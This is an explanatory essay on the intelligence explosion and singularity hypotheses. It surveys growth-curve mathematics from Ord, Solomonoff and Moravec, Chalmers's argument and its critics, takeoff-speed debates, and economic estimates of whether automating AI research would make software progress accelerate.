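Economists later connected the population curve with technology. According to Ord, Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size over the last million years. Kremer modelled population and productivity together, using equations that also reach infinity. By then, computer scientists had already applied the idea to machines instead of people.

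Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines did the research that makes computers better. Ord reduces the argument to a simple series. Suppose AI systems do the work of doubling computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. After that, they run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it takes six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... approaches 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

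Solomonoff's own model was less tidy. He assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that a fixed yearly budget went on artificial computer scientists, who joined the human ones. With his constants filled in, the equation is approximately

dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

where c is the size of the whole research community, counted as 1 at the start, and R is the level of spending. Once c is large the squared term dominates, which makes this another case of r = 2. If R is 1, the budget would buy the equivalent of the entire human community in a year at the starting prices, and by his figures c becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore delays the infinite point less than fivefold.

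He did not take the result literally, because infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the cost of computing would keep falling exponentially. That fall had depended on the same succession of new technologies that Kurzweil later cited, and for those not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

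Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried to find out how optimistic the assumptions had to be to produce a singularity. He began by supposing that computers produce the world's knowledge and that each addition to it multiplies their speed. This gives a singularity, but he called the assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Under weaker assumptions, he found that growth is only exponential if computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, but the singularity returns if it rises with the square of knowledge. The border had to lie between these two cases, where he had expected growth to be well behaved, but he could not solve the equations there. He assumed that just before the singularity appeared, growth would be too fast to compute.

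### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord's paper describes some of the growth in that border region. He drops the assumption that the speed of growth is a power of A and allows any function of A. Each small gain in A takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed of growth at that level, so adding up these times over A's whole rise gives the date when A would become infinite. There is a mathematical singularity if this total is finite; otherwise A never becomes infinite.

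His main example is dA/dt = A log(A). Because the logarithm grows slowly, this equation differs only a little from the one for exponential growth, but A grows much faster. If time is in years and A starts at 10, A is squared about every eight months, reaching 100 after about eight months, 10,000 after 17 and 100 million after 25. Each squaring takes as long as the one before, so an infinite number of them would take forever, and A is finite on every date. In 2001, Kurzweil claimed that technology grows in this doubly exponential way.

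Ord thinks an equation like this could plausibly arise. Let A be the number of AI researchers, and suppose each becomes slightly more productive as A grows, because they learn from one another. If the benefit per researcher rises with the logarithm of A, the total rises with A log(A). He admits that the range of such equations is narrow. Squaring the logarithm would again make growth reach infinity in a finite time, while duplicated work, or ideas that become harder to find, could slow growth to an exponential or less. If this were the only example, he says, the gap between exponential and infinite growth would deserve little more than a footnote.

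### Each round takes time

The gap becomes much wider once the model includes the time each pass through the feedback loop takes. All the equations so far treat growth as continuous, so that the smallest gain immediately speeds up the next one. Ord compares real feedback with a microphone in front of a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, and the volume rises in steps too short to notice. In AI research a step may take months or years, because someone has to design and train a system before it can help with the next one.

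Suppose that gains in the earlier example with r = 2 take effect only once a year. With A starting at 1 and k still 0.5, A is only about 2.6 after two years, when the continuous version becomes infinite. A then reaches about 325 after five years and 1.4 billion after seven. This growth is fast, but A stays finite in every later year because only a finite number of rounds have finished and each has added a finite amount. Stronger feedback cannot change this as long as each round has a minimum length.

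Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, by analogy with populations and epidemics. For A to become infinite, infinitely many rounds have to finish before some date, so the generation times must have a finite sum. It isn't enough for them to approach zero. If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the first hundred rounds take 5.2 years and the first million take 14.4. The total eventually passes any limit. If each round instead takes half as long as the last, as in Solomonoff's simplified series, the total never exceeds a fixed value.

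The total gain, however, must be infinite. If A rises by 1, then by a half, then by a quarter, and so on, its total gain never exceeds 2, no matter how many rounds there are. By Ord's theorem, A has a mathematical singularity exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum.

He illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, every round multiplies A by 2^A, which soon produces numbers too long to write out, but there is no singularity because the generation times shrink only as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the other, the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, while the generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01. A then becomes infinite after about 101 years if the first round takes one year. In such models, how fast the generation time shrinks matters far more than the size of each improvement.

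Ord's argument depends on the wait before an improvement feeds back into research, whether or not progress comes in distinct steps. Laboratories work on many improvements at once, without waiting for one round to end before starting the next, so progress may be smoother than his steps. Ord also covers this case, using a continuous equation in which today's speed of growth depends on A as it was some time earlier. A fixed delay in that equation also rules out an infinite point.

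The demographers who brought up pregnancy in the 1960s made nearly the same argument, but about doubling time. For humans, a minimum generation time does limit the doubling time, because one round of births can add only so many people. AI may not have that limit. If each round multiplied capability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time could fall towards zero while every round still took six months. Ord therefore recommends that companies report their generation times, which a chart of doubling times would not show.

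### Where the equations stop working

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Better training methods take months, and a new way of printing chips can take decades. He suggests that progress might begin as an exponential at human speed, accelerate while AI shortens generation times, and settle into a much faster exponential once they can get no shorter. It would eventually level off near some ceiling. Poor training data or the limits of a type of chip might impose that ceiling long before progress reached any limit on intelligence itself.

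Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field believes capability will become infinite in a finite time. Kurzweil doubted it too. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, he preferred a growth rate of A log(A) because it does not reach infinity in a finite time. The appendix to his 2005 book contains formulas that can give hyperbolic growth, but *Singularity as phase transition* (2011) quotes his reason for dismissing them: "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter". In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the universe's capacity at about 10^90 calculations a second. He wrote that an intelligence with that capacity might seem infinite to people today, but that the number is "decidedly finite".

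A measurement can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Suppose engineers rate an AI system by the average number of tasks it attempts per mistake. A system that fails one task in ten scores 10, and one that fails one in a thousand scores 1,000. If it stops failing, its score becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100% on one set of tasks. Ord similarly warns that the time horizon, a popular measure from the research organisation METR based on the length of the tasks AI can complete, could become infinite while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks do not test.

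No one can confirm from a short run of data that growth is heading for an infinite point. If capability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, many economic models would imply hyperbolic growth. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, capability would still be finite on every date. The outcome depends on how capability feeds back into its own growth at levels nobody has observed yet. Near the border between growth that becomes infinite by some date and growth that never does, a difference too small to measure could decide the outcome.

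This also limits the practical value of Ord's theorem. It classifies curves by their behavior at infinity, and he accepts that real growth will depart from those curves long before then. Over the range that matters to people, a hyperbola that breaks off and a double exponential that levels out could look much alike. A model without a singularity doesn't guarantee a manageable pace either. If AI made its own development ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the earlier rate.

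## What does the argument for runaway self-improvement assume?

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion supports only the claim that a machine better than any person at designing machines could design one better than itself. It leaves open how much better the next machine would be and how long it would take to build, and the people in charge might decide not to build it. Later writers have tried to fill these gaps.

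### Chalmers's version

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, gave the argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is his label for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. He then argues:

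1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades, so his timetable is far looser than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

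Chalmers gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain is a physical machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely, and evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Philosophers such as John Searle reply that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) reports that the philosopher Margaret Boden thought believers in the Singularity misunderstood the many obstacles on the way to AGI. Her objection is a good one against an early date, but it is weaker against Chalmers's premise, which allows centuries for human-level AI to arrive.

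For the step to AI+, Chalmers needs people to make the first human-level AI by an "extendible" method, one that they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction already produces human-level intelligence, but, as he points out, getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain simulation has the same drawback, because a perfect copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning looks extendible, since researchers can usually improve a learning algorithm or train it for longer.

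The last step is Good's argument, written as a chain of machines that each design the next. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, and it designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. If every later machine does the same, the forty-ninth machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the human designers.

### The proportionality thesis

That chain holds only if cleverer machines are better designers to the same degree. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. To put it formally, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x could design. If a is more intelligent than b, the thesis requires

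G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

If humans score 100 and the best machine they can design scores 110, the machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as its designers. Its best design must therefore be at least 1.1 times as good as theirs, so it scores at least 121. The one after that scores at least 133. Chalmers also describes how this could fail. If a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the scores run 110, 115.5, 118.4 and never reach 122.

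The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It also doesn't specify how long each generation takes. If every generation takes equally long, steady 10% gains produce ordinary exponential growth, with a returns parameter of 1. Chalmers bases "soon after" on a separate assumption, that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than the brain. In the extreme case, which he calls a "speed explosion", each generation also works twice as fast as the last, as in Solomonoff's series. Physics rules out continuing that series to infinity, but he thinks both speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human range.

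Chalmers admits that the thesis depends on how intelligence is measured. If it is true on one measure, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He can only ask for a measure that fits our intuitions about who is cleverer than whom, and by how much. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers would not define AI, AI+ or AI++. The 2010 paper does define them, but only by comparison with people and a mouse, on a scale that nobody has constructed.

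Chalmers thought the proportionality thesis was the most promising part of his argument to attack. In 2012 he answered 26 commentaries on his paper in a reply also called *The Singularity*, and he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on that thesis.

### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers distinguishes reasons the argument might be wrong from events that might interrupt the process. A *structural obstacle* would make the proportionality thesis false or useless. Human intelligence might be close to the maximum, people might not be intelligent enough to build anything more intelligent, or the gains might shrink with each generation of machines. A *correlation obstacle* would still allow an intelligence explosion but make it uninteresting, for example if machines kept getting better at programming but not at science or diplomacy.

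Defeaters stop people or machines from building better machines even though they have the capacity to. *Situational defeaters* are unfavourable circumstances such as a world war or an energy shortage. *Motivational defeaters* arise when people or machines do not want to build a successor, or when someone actively prevents it. Chalmers defines defeaters this narrowly because his conclusion that superintelligence will come unless there are defeaters would be almost trivial if anything that prevented superintelligence counted as one. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely.

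The worry that people might not be clever enough to start the process has a long history. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts that von Neumann was thinking about machines that build other machines in the late 1940s. He believed there was a critical level of complexity, below which each machine builds something simpler than itself and above which the process "can become explosive". He meant complexity in general, not intelligence, but the idea is close to Good's and more than a decade older.

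Chalmers's premises and the debates that followed contain seven assumptions:

- Intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising above the human level.
- More intelligent systems are better at designing intelligent systems.
- The gains do not shrink from one generation to the next.
- No outside input holds the loop back.
- The process is fast.
- It takes place in one system or project.
- People do not stop it, or cannot.

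### Is intelligence one quantity?

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published an essay in 2017 arguing that an intelligence explosion was implausible. He thought intelligence was always specialised for some kind of life. A human brain put into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea might not survive more than a few days, so he saw little sense in treating intelligence as something that can simply be turned up. Chollet also argued that most of what we call human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. He said that no single person has ever designed a mind greater than their own, and that people with exceptional IQs rarely have achievements to match. Civilisation as a whole does improve its own methods, he argued, but this has not led to an intelligence explosion.

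Yudkowsky replied the same year by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Evolution specialised the brains of both, yet humans do vastly more things, including many their ancestors never had to do, so something fairly general must differ between the two species. The comparison also limits Chollet's point about civilisation, since a chimpanzee brought up among people and books does not become an engineer. But it shows only that minds can differ greatly in general ability, not that this ability can keep growing.

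Chalmers had already offered a version of his argument that doesn't depend on the concept of intelligence. It needs a capacity that can be used to increase itself, such as programming ability, if better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still. It also needs a link between this capacity and something people care about, such as scientific reasoning. This version avoids much of Chollet's objection, but every link needs its own evidence, because abilities that go together in humans may not go together in machines. Chalmers thinks the case is easier to make for science than for happiness, though he adds that machines good at design might at least learn to design happy machines.

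### Do cleverer systems design better ones?

Chalmers's main example is Alan Turing, the British pioneer of computing. He suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that Chalmers set out to show that intelligence improves design, but his example starts from Turing's ability as a designer. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. Thorstad adds that the argument is no stronger if it is about design ability throughout, because Turing's machines could not design anything and his own lead over the average person was not small. Thorstad also objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available.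 These fair criticisms do not refute the proportionality thesis, but they leave it with very little support from history.

Machines can also improve without becoming better designers. Zhang and colleagues use the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. In the weak kind, a system gets better at a task by a fixed method, as when a chess program learns by playing against itself. Playing better chess doesn't make it better at inventing learning methods. In the strong kind, which Good's argument requires, the method itself improves. Zhang and colleagues think no system in use has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement.

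### Do the gains shrink?

Thorstad mainly disputes the assumption that self-improving machines would sustain rapid growth in intelligence. He accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the first fish are easy to catch because they live in shallow water and take any bait, while those left are deeper and warier. Many economists have found that research gets harder in a similar way. Thorstad thinks the difficulty comes from the problems that remain, so machine researchers would face it too, and even a slight decline in research productivity would become a large one over many generations of machines.

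Even if discoveries become steadily harder to make, they could still arrive faster if each improvement made AI researchers sufficiently more capable, or sufficiently cheaper to run in larger numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the condition for an explosion in one economic model. It defines one return for efficiency and another for capability, and divides both by a term for how quickly ideas get harder to find. In this model, software alone produces an explosion only if both adjusted returns are above 1, so a very strong return on efficiency cannot make up for a weak one on capability.

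Bostrom made a more ambitious case in *Superintelligence*, using the equation

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one unit of intelligence. If a system does its own design work, optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. Bostrom also considers a case where recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so that a system twice as intelligent is twice as easy to improve. Intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to I², which makes the growth hyperbolic. In his illustration, intelligence multiplies a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

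Bostrom justifies the falling recalcitrance by supposing that AI systems have been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, because chip makers had to put far more research into each doubling over time, and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became that much more intelligent.

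Thorstad adds that the computing power used in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs has grown exponentially, while performance has improved only linearly. The choice of scale that troubled Chalmers matters most here. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points of difference multiplying the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that has grown exponentially. The odds of winning at chess would qualify, but he could reasonably answer that nobody thinks they measure intelligence.

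### Replies to Thorstad

Thorstad also argues that sustained growth at such rates would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence from its proponents. He finds that Chalmers and Bostrom mostly offer possibilities. Bostrom suggests, for example, that an AI could improve quickly by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the library, and that it has helped us only to a limited extent.

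Some versions of the claim are less extraordinary than others. Thorstad attacks the hypothesis that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply in *rebooting the singularity* that a weaker version is easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version that Thorstad attacks, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model of when such growth should occur.

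A commenter on their paper questioned whether twice as much computing power gives twice as many AI researchers, since copies of one AI are identical, while human colleagues bring different training and ideas. Kirk-Giannini answered with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented engineer at a leading laboratory. A company that keeps hiring engineers eventually has to accept weaker ones, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could retrain in a new speciality. The commenter agreed that a couple of copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but objected that a whole company of Avas would share her blind spots, and thought scientific progress usually needed people who disagreed with one another. They therefore disagree mostly about the effect of having a great many copies, as an intelligence explosion would involve.

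*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a middle position. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change AI enough in a short time to matter for safety. This seems a fair assessment of Thorstad's arguments, which are strongest against a thousandfold gain in months. They are much weaker against a few large gains over several years, and those gains would be enough to alarm people who work on AI safety.

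### What could hold the loop back from outside?

A loop can only run as fast as its slowest necessary part. In an example Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues, engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, so the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Better chips require mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad doubts that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient at once. Chalmers accepts that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+ and thinks those machines would probably find more.

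Experiments are another outside input. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated researchers who had to choose which of many hypotheses to test. Luuk defined intelligence as the probability of picking the best available hypothesis instead of a random one. A researcher with a 90% probability could finish at most nine times as fast as one with a 10% probability, and the measured advantage ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. Even a researcher who always picked the best hypothesis took about 95 times longer when the tests were slow, as in a physical laboratory, than when they were quick, as on a computer.

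Luuk's ceiling comes partly from the simulation's design, in which each test takes the same time no matter who runs it. A cleverer researcher might invent a quicker test or find a way to do without one. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work largely avoids the problem. AI research is mostly digital, so the need for physical experiments limits self-improvement less than it limits the cures and new materials that a superintelligence might produce.

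The loop also needs a way to tell whether a change was an improvement. According to Zhang and colleagues, current self-modifying systems still rely on tests written by people, and those that judge their own work tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Improvement is easier to check in programming and mathematics, because a computer can run a program or check a proof, but nobody has a comparable test for good judgement.

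### How fast would the takeoff be?

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In a 2008 passage that Luuk quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that self-improvement would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less" after a critical point. Both argued that people exaggerate the distance between a dull person and a genius. On a scale that starts with a mouse, they argued, all humans are close together, so an AI that reached the human range would soon pass all of it. Chess is a counterexample, at least for one narrow skill. Programs were playing in amateur tournaments by the late 1960s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

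Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slower. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at research, people will already be using a less capable but still useful one to speed up their work. The change should therefore appear in the economy before superintelligence arrives. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now takes well over a decade to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history.

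### One project or a whole economy?

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this for several weeks in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought a small team with a few deep insights might build a system that improved itself until it outclassed the rest of the world combined. He called this "foom". Hanson expected AI to improve through many small advances that companies would copy, buy and sell. Farming and industry had spread that way, and the first farmers did not gain control over everyone else.

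Hanson tested Yudkowsky's idea against the career of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools. His laboratory was brilliant and influential, but it did not pull far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because the tools made writing and editing easier but did not improve the brains that did the inventing. That difference is real, but it means that Engelbart's career cannot confirm foom either.

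Large language models have since given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A single general training method produced abilities that researchers had once expected to build one at a time, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on a few powerful ideas. But the models' dependence on enormous quantities of human writing and computing power looks more like Hanson's picture, as does the fact that several companies have produced systems of similar ability within months of one another.

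Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He noted that AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing a network, preparing data and testing results. Different AI services could do these tasks and improve one another, so recursive self-improvement would happen across an industry rather than within one machine. Together, the services might exceed human ability in every field without any single machine that had its own long-term goals or rewrote its own code.

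The usual objection is that customers will want a single system that can carry out a long task on its own, so companies will build one even if they don't have to. Luuk describes the rapid spread of AI agents that browse the web, run code and use other software without supervision, which suggests that the objection has some merit. But an agent can be one service among many, and its existence does not mean that one company will get far ahead of all the others.

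### Could people stop it?

When Chalmers raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they agreed that the government would probably not try to prevent AI or AI+, because that would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. Vinge gave the same reason for thinking that the Singularity will happen if it can. The prediction depends on rivalry between states, and it would fail if the rivals feared the machines more than each other and could monitor each other's work. Chalmers thought active prevention was entirely possible, but doubted that it could succeed indefinitely.

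An AI+ might also choose not to build a more intelligent successor, either because it concludes that one would not be in its interests or because its designers made it unwilling. Proponents might reply that one AI+ with a strong desire for greater successors is enough to keep the process going. Chalmers thinks that may be correct if this machine comes first, but if others are already in place, they might be able to control it.

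### Which Singularity needs which assumption?

Few of the Singularity's meanings depend on all seven assumptions. In the table, "yes" means that the Singularity in that sense would not happen if the assumption were false.

| Meaning | Intelligence keeps rising | Cleverer systems design better ones | Gains do not shrink | No outside limit | Fast takeoff | One project | Nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
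| Intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | Yes | Yes | Yes, until superintelligence | Yes, until superintelligence | Decades will do | No | Yes |
| Foom (Yudkowsky) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Prediction horizon (Vinge) | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Merger with machines (Kurzweil) | Yes | No | Yes, across technologies | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New growth mode (Hanson) | No | No | No | In part | No | No | Yes |
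| Infinite progress | Some quantity must | Some feedback must exist | They may, slowly | Yes, forever | Yes, without limit | No | Yes |

Vinge's version withstands nearly all of Thorstad's objections, because one lasting population of greater-than-human minds would create a prediction horizon even if those minds never improved. Chollet's objection threatens it more. Hanson's version, by contrast, works even if machines only match human workers, so it doesn't depend on intelligence being a single quantity. But the machines must be able to do nearly all kinds of work, and factories must be able to produce them quickly. The entry for shrinking gains under infinite progress follows from Ord's theorem.

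### What AI researchers think of the argument

Katja Grace and colleagues put a version of the argument to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and reported the results in 2017. In this version, if AI systems did nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Of those who answered, 29% thought the argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about an even chance, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

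Preliminary results from a 2022 repeat of the survey were similar, according to the working-paper version of *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022). Grace and her colleagues asked again in 2023, in a survey of 2,778 researchers, though not all of them saw this question. The answers had barely changed, with just under a third finding the argument likely and slightly less than half finding it unlikely.

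The question leaves out several of the seven assumptions. It assumes that AI can do the research, and it doesn't mention superintelligence or a single dominant project. The rest is mostly about speed. A researcher who expected AI to improve itself steadily and reach superintelligence after twenty years would accept Chalmers's argument but should still have answered "unlikely".

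## Would each improvement make the next one easier or harder?

Thorstad expected self-improving machines to improve more slowly as the easy discoveries ran out. Whether they would depends on how much research each improvement adds, compared with how much harder it makes the next one. Economists treat this as an empirical question, and several have recently tried to measure it for AI.

### The research equation

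Most modellers start from an equation that the American economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, allows for two teams trying the same idea and for the time large groups spend on coordination. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β (beta), which is greater than zero, represents ideas getting harder to find as technology advances.

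Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δL^λ/A^β. With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so technology improves by a smaller percentage each year. Steady growth needs ever more researchers. Jones suggested that technology had increased their number in the past by allowing the population to grow.

Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two colleagues looked for this pattern in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided the growth rate in various fields by the amount of research, and called the result research productivity. It halved about every 13 years in the US economy as a whole. The chip industry needed more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s to keep Moore's law going.

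These figures don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. The transistor count therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, and each doubling of the count needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If the chips themselves had been the researchers, each doubling would have supplied 100% more of them. Chips don't do research, and the industry also spent heavily on equipment, so the comparison proves nothing about AI. But it shows that research can get much harder, but too slowly to stop a feedback loop.

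### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems take over all the research. Ord sets the amount of research labour equal to computing power, C, times the efficiency of the AI software, which A now stands for:

L = C × A

More efficient software means that the same computers can run more AI researchers. If C stays constant, Jones's equation becomes

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, where the returns parameter r is 1 + λ − β. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent was 1 − β, which is always below 1. With AI researchers, r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

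Because A measures only efficiency, an explosion in this model produces more and more AI workers of the same ability. Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more precise name. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses r to mean something different, which is how many times AI software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. In Jones's terms this is λ/β, and a clearer name is the doubling return. It passes 1 when the exponent does, but the two numbers otherwise differ, as two worked cases show. Both cases assume no duplication, so λ is 1.

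| | Explosion | Fizzle |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling return, λ/β | 3 | 0.7 |
| Returns parameter, r = 1 + λ − β | 1.67 | 0.57 |
| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.26 times | 2.69 times |
| AI labour available, compared with the last doubling | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | 0.63 times | 1.35 times |

If the first doubling takes a month and the doubling return is 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the equation reaches infinity after about 81 days. If the doubling return is 0.7, the second doubling takes about six weeks, the third nearly eight, and growth keeps slowing.

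Eth and Davidson calculate that even if an intelligence explosion fizzled, AI capacity would grow about 30-fold in the first year. They very roughly estimate its current growth, from software and hardware together, at 64-fold a year, and treat the two figures as similar because both are so uncertain. So a failed explosion could sustain roughly today's pace of growth for a year, starting from systems that can already replace AI researchers.

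### Measuring AI software

Even before AI does all the work, researchers can estimate the doubling return by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. "Software" here covers algorithms, training methods, data, and the tools people build around a model, but not the computers.

The best data Eth and Davidson found come from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch used the number of people publishing relevant papers as a proxy for research effort and estimated a doubling return of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and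 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem.

These figures mostly leave out gains in what AI can do, as opposed to how efficiently it does it. They also leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run. After allowing for both, Eth and Davidson put the doubling return at about 1 to 4. But computing power grew quickly throughout the years they studied, and some of the software progress may have depended on that growth. With hardware fixed, they lower the estimate to about 0.5 to 2. They put the chance that fully automating AI research would then set off a software explosion at 30% to 60%, if people did nothing to prevent it.

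Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, show each step of a similar calculation:

| Step | Doubling return afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from Epoch's image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| Add the gain in ability from more efficient training | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after training | 4 |
| Stop the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
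| Remove the easy gains that each new scale of hardware offers | 1.7 |
| Let returns worsen until 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a direct measurement. For the second, they chose a multiplier of 2, between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. The steps are in effect multiplied together, so leaving out this one would halve the final figure to 0.6, which would imply that progress slows down rather than explodes.

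Davidson and Houlden set the range at 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of 1.2 to three times 1.2, and spread the probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale. This puts nearly 60% of the probability above 1, so their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after automation follows directly from the range they chose. They acknowledge this and describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

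Their simulation also includes an immediate jump in speed when AI takes over the research. They assume that the company replaces every human researcher with 30 AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, and that this makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They estimate about a 60% chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress at the recent pace into less than a year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. The initial jump accounts for much of this, which is why progress can be so rapid even when the doubling return is only slightly above 1.

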